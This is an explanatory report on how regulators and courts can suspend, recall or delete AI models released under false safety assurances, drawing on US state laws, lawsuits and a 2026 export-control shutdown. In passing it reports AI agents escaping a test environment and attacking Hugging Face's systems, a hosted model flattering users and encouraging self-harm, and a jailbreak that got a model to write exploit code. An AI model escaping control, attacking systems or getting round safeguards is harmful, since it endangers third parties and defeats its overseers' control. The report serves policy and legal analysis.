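# Withdrawing AI models obtained or deployed under false safety assurances

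## Models, copies and safety assurances

When someone has released or obtained an AI model on the basis of a false statement about safety, regulators and courts can order a company to switch the model off temporarily, stop supplying it, recall copies it has distributed, or destroy it. The false statement may come from the developer (the company that trained the model), which claimed tests or protections that did not exist, or from a customer or laboratory that promised to handle the model safely in order to receive it. How much an order achieves depends largely on whose computers hold the model.

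### Weights and who holds them

A modern AI model has two parts: the architecture, which is a fixed sequence of calculations, and the weights, which are the numbers those calculations use. A language model turns the input text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by large tables of weights, layer after layer, and ends with a probability for each possible next piece of text. During training, software adjusts the weights over a huge number of examples until the model predicts well. The weights are then stored in ordinary files. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a report on a tool for tracing where models come from, gives the size of a model with seven billion weights as roughly 15 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Anyone with the files and the architecture can run the model, and a person who returns the files can keep a copy.

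A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls, or that a cloud company operates for the developer under contract. Customers use the model through an app or an API (application programming interface) and never receive the weights. With a distributed model, people outside the developer's control hold the weights. The best-known kind is the open-weight model, which anyone may download, but a model also becomes distributed when its developer licenses the weights to a single hospital, or when an employee leaks them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025. Leaks had already happened by then, including that of a Meta language model that someone put online in early 2023, which NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, cited in a 2024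 report on open weights.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI releases to show the practical difference between hosted and downloadable models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It later released gpt-oss-120b as downloadable weights, which reached more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to use it, but it could not have replaced the copies they already had.

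Some distributed copies are easier to reach than others. Hugging Face can take down a model's page, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier for casual users, though not for anyone who has stored or reposted a copy. NTIA observed that people tend to run very large or heavily used models in commercial data centres, whose operators can be served with a legal demand. Small models can run on a laptop. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no central site could take it down. In such cases the developer may not know who has the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that developers have no central point from which to monitor how people use, alter or pass on downloaded weights.

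### One model and its descendants

People often alter a distributed model before they use it. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads and found a growing layer of intermediaries who adapt, compress and repackage other people's models. One such group, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models published in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

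Anything built from a model is a derived artefact. To illustrate the main types, suppose a developer called Alder trains a model, Heron, and sells access to it through an API. Alder also sends the weights to Marsh Health, which makes software for hospitals, and to Brightwater, a research laboratory that promises to keep them on its own machines. Brightwater posts the weights online anyway, and volunteers download them. A competitor with an ordinary API account saves thousands of Heron's answers and trains its own model on them.

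| Model | Who made it, and from what | Method | What it holds of Heron's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron-Med | Marsh Health, from its licensed copy | Fine-tuning | Nearly everything, slightly altered |
| Heron-Law and Heron-Code | Volunteers, from the posted copy | Fine-tuning | Nearly everything, slightly altered |
| Heron-Small | A volunteer, from the posted copy | Compression | Everything, rounded off |
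| Heron-Duo | A volunteer, from Heron-Law and Heron-Code | Merging | Nearly everything, with a blend of two sets of changes |
| Wren | The competitor, from Heron's answers | Distillation | Nothing |

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, and it changes the weights only slightly. Some people save just the changes, in a small file called an adapter, which is useless without the original model. Compression usually means quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Another method, pruning, removes some weights. Bin Adil and Aamir used a 4.4-gigabyte quantized version of a seven-billion-weight Mistral model.

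Merging needs no new training. The volunteer averages two models, weight by weight. If one weight is 0.500 in Heron, 0.520 in Heron-Law and 0.490 in Heron-Code, and the merge gives the law model a share of 0.6 and the code model 0.4, the merged weight is 0.6 × 0.520 + 0.4 × 0.490 = 0.508. Because the shares add up to one, this equals 0.500 + 0.6 × 0.020 − 0.4 × 0.010, which is Heron's full weight plus a mixture of the two models' small changes to it. Most merging methods work this way or nearly so, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, and the parents are normally fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

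Unlike the other kinds of copying, distillation does not use the original model's weights. A "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a "teacher", so Wren has Heron's habits and some of its abilities, but comparing their weights would not reveal the connection. The competitor needed only Heron's answers, which customers receive even when the developer hosts the model and keeps the weights.

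Real families can be much bigger. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and described one family in detail, that of IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 descendants across five generations. Thirteen of the base model's eighteen direct offspring were quantized copies, and only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had offspring of their own. The count of 146 includes only recorded relationships. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier measurement that more than 60% of the models on the site name no parent, so Alder could not find all of Heron's descendants by looking them up.

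Alder's safety claims about Heron do not extend to models derived from it either, because a test covers only the particular model tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers removed a model's safety training with a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. If Heron-Law gives dangerous answers, Alder's statement about Heron may still have been true.

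### What counts as a safety assurance

A safety assurance is any statement or promise about a model's testing, safeguards, risks or handling that other people rely on. The most general kind is the published safety framework, in which a developer explains how it will judge whether a model is too dangerous to release and what it will do if it is. These frameworks consist largely of "if-then" commitments to add specific protections if a model has specific capabilities. A system card is narrower: it accompanies one release and lists the tests the developer ran on that model and their results. A model card is similar but often shorter.

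Developers also make statements directly to governments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that in September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Other assurances are in private contracts, such as a clause in which Alder guarantees to Marsh Health that it has tested Heron on drug dosages. Recipients make promises too, such as Brightwater's undertaking to keep the weights secure. Under many open-weight licences, every downloader promises to avoid certain uses or to pass the same conditions on. NTIA noted that these promises can be hard to enforce, and Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to loosen from a parent model to the models derived from it, sometimes departing from the original terms.

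Holding a developer to a framework requires establishing which version was in force. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every version he could retrieve from the twelve developers that had published a framework and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if a vague mention counts. In nine cases the company replaced the text under the same web address or version label. An AI system did the first round of coding and no second person coded the material independently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but people who saved a developer's framework at different times could clearly hold different documents.

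### Four ways an assurance can be false

The simplest kind of false assurance is a lie. For example, Alder's testers find that Heron gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, but Alder states in its published system card that Heron does not.

An assurance can also rest on a test that nobody ran. Outsiders find this hard to establish because an unpublished test looks the same to them as one that was never run. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a similar accusation against OpenAI by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework, as California law requires, under which it would assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. It then released three models, including GPT-6 Astra, without giving tiers in their system cards. OpenAI did publish evaluations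 of the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law. But the older framework has no loss-of-control category, so the Midas Project's complaint is strongest on that risk.

An assurance may also rely on a safeguard that exists but does not work. In July 2026 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while it was testing dangerous models in an environment with exploitable flaws. A company spokesperson, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, replied that OpenAI had made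 an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that the suit singled it out over something every major AI laboratory had identified. If OpenAI's staff believed the test environment was secure, the assurance was a mistake. But the complaint alleges that the company carried on despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient, which would put the case much nearer to a lie.

A developer can make a promise sincerely and break it later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of xAI, which promised in its safety framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. xAI may have been sincere when it made the promise. Each body of law has its own test for whether a broken promise, an honest mistake or an omission counts as a false statement.

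### Deployed on a false claim, or obtained by one

Whether the developer or the recipient made the false statement matters a great deal. When Alder lies in Heron's system card, it misleads customers, the public and perhaps a regulator, and the model may be unsafe for everyone who uses it. A government can direct its order at Alder, which controls the hosted version and knows whom it licensed. But Marsh Health stands to lose a product it built in good faith.

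When Brightwater lies to Alder to get the weights, Heron may still be as safe as Alder claimed, and other customers can go on using it. Alder will want Brightwater to return its copy and stop using the model, and would normally bring that claim itself, in contract or fraud. A customer who gives a false name or purpose to open an API account is a simpler case because Alder can close the account, though it cannot take back the answers the customer has already saved.

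### The four remedies

Suspension is a temporary stop on access that the authority or the company can lift. For example, Alder blocks requests to Heron while testers repeat a disputed evaluation, and restores service if the result is good. Withdrawal stops further supply, so Alder signs no new customers and sends out no more weights, but Marsh Health keeps the copy it has. Recall applies to copies already supplied, so Alder would have to get Marsh Health's copy back, disable it or otherwise take it out of use. The EU's AI Act has its own definitions of withdrawal and recall.

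Model deletion is an order to destroy a model and often its derived artefacts. Lawyers also call it algorithmic disgorgement or algorithmic destruction, but writers use these terms differently. In *Explaining model disgorgement*, a guide for privacy professionals, LaLonde uses "destruction" for scrapping the whole model and "disgorgement" for removing the effect of particular training data while keeping the rest. He compares disgorgement to getting the butter back out of a baked cake. Unlearning is a family of techniques for doing roughly this, by changing a finished model so that it loses the effect of certain data or a certain ability. LaLonde points out that where unlearning fails, an order to remove the data becomes in practice an order to destroy the model.

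For each of these remedies, it must be clear what triggers it, who can order it and what it requires. An authority may have to prove that the developer lied, or a missing document or a serious risk may be enough whatever the developer believed. The order may come from a regulator acting on its own authority, a court, or a company relying on its contract. It must spell out what has to be done, because "delete Heron" could mean erasing one file, or erasing every backup and Heron-Med too, with or without proof of deletion.

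An order to withdraw a model would reach some copies more easily than others. NTIA concluded that restrictions on open-weight models work best before release, since afterwards it may be impossible to remove an ability from circulation entirely. Suspending Heron would cut off its API customers almost at once. A recall could reach Marsh Health, which has a contract and a known address. The volunteers who made Heron-Small and Heron-Duo may be anonymous and in other countries. Wren would fall outside even an order that covered every model containing Heron's weights.

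## When a safety assurance counts as false in law

Regulators and courts can act on a false safety assurance only if a law holds the developer responsible for it. In the United States, that law may be a general ban on deceiving customers or one of two new state laws about the most powerful AI models. Authorities can seek fines or injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it) under these laws, but none of the three mentions withdrawing or recalling a model.

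### Deception under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement, and courts use much the same test. The FTC must show that a company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the company was addressing a particular group, such as hospital pharmacists, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group instead. The claim, omission or act must also be material, meaning likely to affect a customer's decision about the product. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material.

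Suppose Alder advertises that it tested Heron on 5,000 drug-dosage questions when it ran only 500. A hospital would take the number at face value and would care about it, so the claim is deceptive. The FTC does not have to prove that Alder meant to mislead anyone or that any hospital actually believed the advertisement.

Section 5 also works well against claims about tests that nobody ran. Under a 1984 FTC policy, a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and a company that says "tests show" must already have those tests. If Alder invents a result, it normally cannot defend the claim by testing Heron afterwards and getting the same result.

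Statements about catastrophic risks fit the materiality requirement less easily. If Alder lies about whether Heron can help someone make a nerve agent, people could die, but a customer who uses Heron to write marketing copy might have bought it anyway. The FTC would probably rely on its presumption that express claims are material, and Alder would try to show that its customers choose models based on price and performance.

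The FTC can bring the case before its own administrative judge to obtain a cease-and-desist order, or ask a federal court for an injunction. It can usually seek fines only when a company has broken an earlier order or a specific rule. A cease-and-desist order or injunction normally applies to the claim and not to the product, so Alder could correct its advertisement and go on selling Heron. The FTC has made some companies delete models, mostly in settlements over misused personal data.

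### California's SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The Act would therefore cover a false claim about nerve agents but not one about drug dosages.

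The Act applies to "frontier developers", who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. If Alder is one, it must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The Act lists ten subjects the framework must address, including how Alder decides that a model is dangerous and how it secures unreleased weights, but Alder chooses what to promise on each. With every new model, Alder must also publish a summary of its risk assessments under the framework and their results, which can go in a system card.

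SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither ban applies if the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

That defence requires both good faith and reasonableness. Suppose an error in an Alder engineer's test script makes it skip half the questions about nerve agents, and Alder reports a clean result. Alder acted in good faith, but the state could still argue that a reasonable company would have checked how many questions the script had run. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments made the bill less strict by adding the good-faith exception and cutting the maximum penalty from $10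 million to $1 million.

Only the state Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the Act without facing a fine under it. For a large developer, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. But the Act does not explain how to count violations, and the state might argue that repeating a false sentence in five system cards counts as five violations.

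Large developers also owe a penalty if they fail to publish a required document, report a serious incident or comply with their own framework. The good-faith exception does not cover these failures. In ordinary deception law, a company that promises outside testing before every release and later skips it can argue that it meant the promise when it made it. Under SB 53, though, if the promise is in Alder's framework, the state only has to show that Alder broke it.

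SB 53 gives the state no power to suspend or withdraw a model. It provides for injunctions only to protect employees who face retaliation for reporting dangers or violations. However, the Act leaves remedies under other laws intact.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The original, published in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422 (Violations)* (2026), allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment replaced that version with wording close to California's, including the same two bans on false statements and the same good-faith exception.

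| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each subject |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for it | The Attorney General | The Attorney General |
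| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to take a model off the market | None | None |

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a licensing scheme, but a true licence could be revoked, and Alder would then have to stop. The disclosure statement covers ownership, addresses and contact details, not safety. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the penalty for failing to file it or to correct false information in it is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a year, plus any unpaid costs.

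An older and more powerful New York statute, Section 63(12) of the Executive Law, lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a business activity that involves repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. The RAISE Act preserves existing remedies, so the Attorney General could try to use a series of false safety statements as grounds for such an order. The judge would then decide whether to stop the statements or the model.

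### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that complained again in September about GPT-6 Astra, said OpenAI had apparently released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards.

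OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, as it had explained in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, but acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure it and relies on proxy tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

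Under SB 53, whether OpenAI complied with its framework depends on what the framework's text means, and good faith is no excuse if OpenAI misread it. It would be harder to prove that OpenAI made a misleading statement about its compliance, because a company that sincerely holds a plausible reading can argue that its statement was reasonable. The safety report's clarification of the framework may also have been a change to it. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the Act is unclear on whether the developer can release a model under the new version in the meantime.

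The FTC is stricter about vague wording. Under its 1983 policy statement, if reasonable customers could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the company is responsible for the false one. A California court could borrow that rule, or the contract-law practice of reading an unclear term against the party that wrote it. But judges are reluctant to fine a company for breaking a rule whose meaning was uncertain. If that reluctance prevailed, developers would have a reason to write vague assurances, since a numerical threshold is easier to break than a general aim. New York's requirement of detail may weaken that incentive a little.

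The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public by early December 2026. The September complaint that Forlini reported, about risk tiers missing from system cards, may be easier to pursue. If OpenAI's framework required those assessments, the state could rely on their absence without having to prove any statement false.

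### Florida and California turn to older laws

On 1 June 2026 Florida sued five OpenAI companies, and Altman personally, in a state court in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims. Four are under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's counterpart to Section 5, and allege unfair practices, unconscionable practices, deceptive practices and collecting children's data without parental consent. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (conduct that harms the community at large).

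In its deception claim, Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe and adequately tested. The state's main example is GPT-4o. According to the state, OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release a new model, moved its own launch up to the day before Google's, and spent one week on an evaluation that needed months. Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who asked for more time.

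Some of the statements Florida quotes are easier to challenge than others. OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission" is close to what lawyers call puffery, praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on. Its claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" is more specific, and Florida can compare it with the actual defaults. Florida says these include no age check on the free version and no parental controls unless a family links its accounts. The claim about testing falls between the two, because the length of an evaluation is a fact but whether one week was adequate is a question for expert witnesses.

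Florida can win on deception without proving that anyone relied on these statements. The test, which it quotes from the state's Supreme Court, is whether a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. Fraudulent misrepresentation is harder to prove because it normally requires a person who believed the false statement and acted on it. In that count, Florida alleges that consumers relied on OpenAI's assurances when deciding whether to use ChatGPT, but it names no one who did. At trial, OpenAI could ask which customers saw the statements and whether they would have behaved differently without them.

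Florida protects honest error less than California does. It can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and "wilful" includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. A careless developer can therefore owe the penalty even if it believed its own safety assurances.

Florida also wants damages and permanent injunctions, including one against further misrepresentation of ChatGPT's risks. It does not ask the court to withdraw or delete a model, but it does ask for a ban on all the practices it describes as unlawful, including offering a dangerous product without adequate safety testing. If a judge granted that in full, OpenAI might in effect have to suspend a model in Florida until it had done more tests. No ruling on Florida's claims was publicly known by early December. In November, the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes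 After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that at least eight states had sued over ChatGPT's effects on users. OpenAI has responded that it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving the model.

California also turned to older laws when it sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 did not cover the attack, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thought this was a mistake. The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had asked the state in August to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

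The California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute. The Unfair Competition Law allows a judge to order whatever is necessary to prevent an unfair or deceptive business practice, and the state does not have to prove that anyone relied on a false statement. A nuisance claim does not require a false statement. The state has to show that OpenAI's conduct endangers the public, and the remedy is abatement, an order to end the danger. California wants the judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, so an order could cover how OpenAI tests unreleased models as well as what it says about them.

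The state has had trouble getting evidence. It served OpenAI with a subpoena in September and alleges that the company answered with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI did tell the state that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Investigators need a developer's records to establish what it knew when it gave an assurance. SB 53 helps in one respect, because a developer that redacts part of a required document must keep the full version for five years.

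Attorneys general can also ask a company to stop. In August fifteen of them, including Florida's, wrote to Altman about the same attack. In the letter, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they asked OpenAI to "immediately cease and desist" from internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking, until it showed that it could run them safely. Despite the wording, this was a request and not an order like the FTC's, so OpenAI could refuse it without breaking the law. They also told OpenAI to preserve its records. Ignoring that instruction could have legal consequences, because courts can punish a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit.

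### Voluntary promises

The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is weaker than any of these laws. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that it was described as a "statement of principles" and that the companies would voluntarily follow its internal controls. Signing the accord and then doing nothing does not by itself break a law.

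A company's voluntary promise can become binding if the company repeats it in a legally enforceable document. If Alder signs an accord to hire outside auditors and then writes the same commitment into its SB 53 framework, California can fine it for not hiring them. Alder could avoid this by leaving the commitment out, or by removing it later and publishing a justification. If Alder puts the promise in a contract with Marsh Health, Marsh Health can sue if Alder breaks it.

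If Alder advertises the promise to customers, the law on deception applies, and it treats forecasts differently from facts. "An outside auditor has examined Heron" is a factual claim that is true or false on the day Alder makes it. "We will hire an outside auditor by the spring" is misleading only if Alder did not intend to do it or had no reasonable basis for expecting to. Missing the deadline does not prove either. But if Alder abandons the plan in January and still has the sentence on its website in March, it is misleading customers about its present intentions, and an official could quote its internal messages to show this.

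Lying to a US agency about a material fact in a matter within its jurisdiction is a federal crime, so a company that sent officials invented test results could be prosecuted even if the scheme was voluntary. An honest mistake would not be a crime. Regulators with power over a product can also suspend its use. California suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023, partly because the company had misrepresented safety information. In the European Union, a developer can be fined for misleading the regulators who enforce the AI Act.

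## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The US government has also forced models offline without accusing anyone of a false statement. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that evening, and the department lifted the last of its controls on 30 June. The department was responding to a reported weakness in Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that the weakness was serious, and nobody found that the company's safety assurances were false.

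### The launch and Amazon's report

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different protections, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. It set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would usually still reach only harmless material.

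Anthropic gave a limited assurance about jailbreaking, which means getting past a model's safeguards. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But Anthropic warned at launch that probably no developer could prevent every jailbreak, and that someone would eventually find a universal one.

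Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around one of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon took the findings to administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

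### The shutdown

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and gave no further details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls that Amazon had found a narrow bypass rather than a general failure of the safeguards.

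At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

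For an individual, "foreign person" means roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The letter made no exception for Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

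### What the bypass showed

The fullest public account of the government's reasons came from David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had broken through the guardrails separating Fable from the cyber abilities of Mythos, and that the administration reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks also pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and argued that a bypass giving access to such a weapon could hardly be minor. He accused Anthropic of putting its product ahead of safety, but not of lying about its tests.

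Other officials gave a similar account. One told Politico that the controls were a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Semafor, citing an unnamed source, reported that officials also acted because they suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that it blocks access from China and that the White House had never raised this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak.

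Anthropic argued that Amazon had obtained nothing new. It reviewed Amazon's report and found that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them. In later tests, three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She considered the model's answers ordinary help for people defending their systems.

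Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a strong interest in the result, though anyone with Amazon's report and access to the same models could repeat them. They are good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained gave attackers little new, but weaker evidence about what else a skilled attacker might have extracted from Fable by developing the method further. Anthropic said the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but the government had only days of public use to judge from.

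*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two ways to decide when a model needs controls. A government can ask whether the model adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, or only whether it has a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's tests nearly settle the question under the first approach and are almost irrelevant under the second. Hoefer sees a serious argument for each. Restricting a widely available ability greatly burdens American companies and their allies and denies adversaries little, but a government that waits for proof that an ability is new may act too late.

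Lutnick's letter did not state which approach the department had taken. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This suggests that officials worried less about the particular vulnerabilities in Amazon's report than about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed.

### Restoring access

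Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

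Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the few remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. That figure applies to one technique and does not measure resistance to others. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

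When the classifier blocks a request to Fable, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's comparison, so the fix probably did little to keep this information from attackers, but it did close the gap that officials had complained about. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

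Anthropic also agreed, as conditions, to proactively look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to the German broadcaster DW. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

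This gave the government a remedy for broken safety promises that it had not needed in June. If Anthropic stopped reporting malicious activity, Lutnick could restrict the models again without going to court or proving deception. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a developer that breaks its own safety framework faces a fine but keeps its model on the market. Anthropic's other public promises included early government access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and computing power for government testing. Lutnick's reservation would cover these promises only if they were among the commitments made to the department.

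### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Part of the dispute was about what counts as a serious jailbreak, and the industry had no agreed measure. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The version it published on 30 June scores a jailbreak on four criteria, two for what an attacker gains and two for how quickly the jailbreak could become a practical problem.

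| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can already do the same | Even experts could work significantly faster |
| Breadth | It helps with only a narrow set of attacks | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
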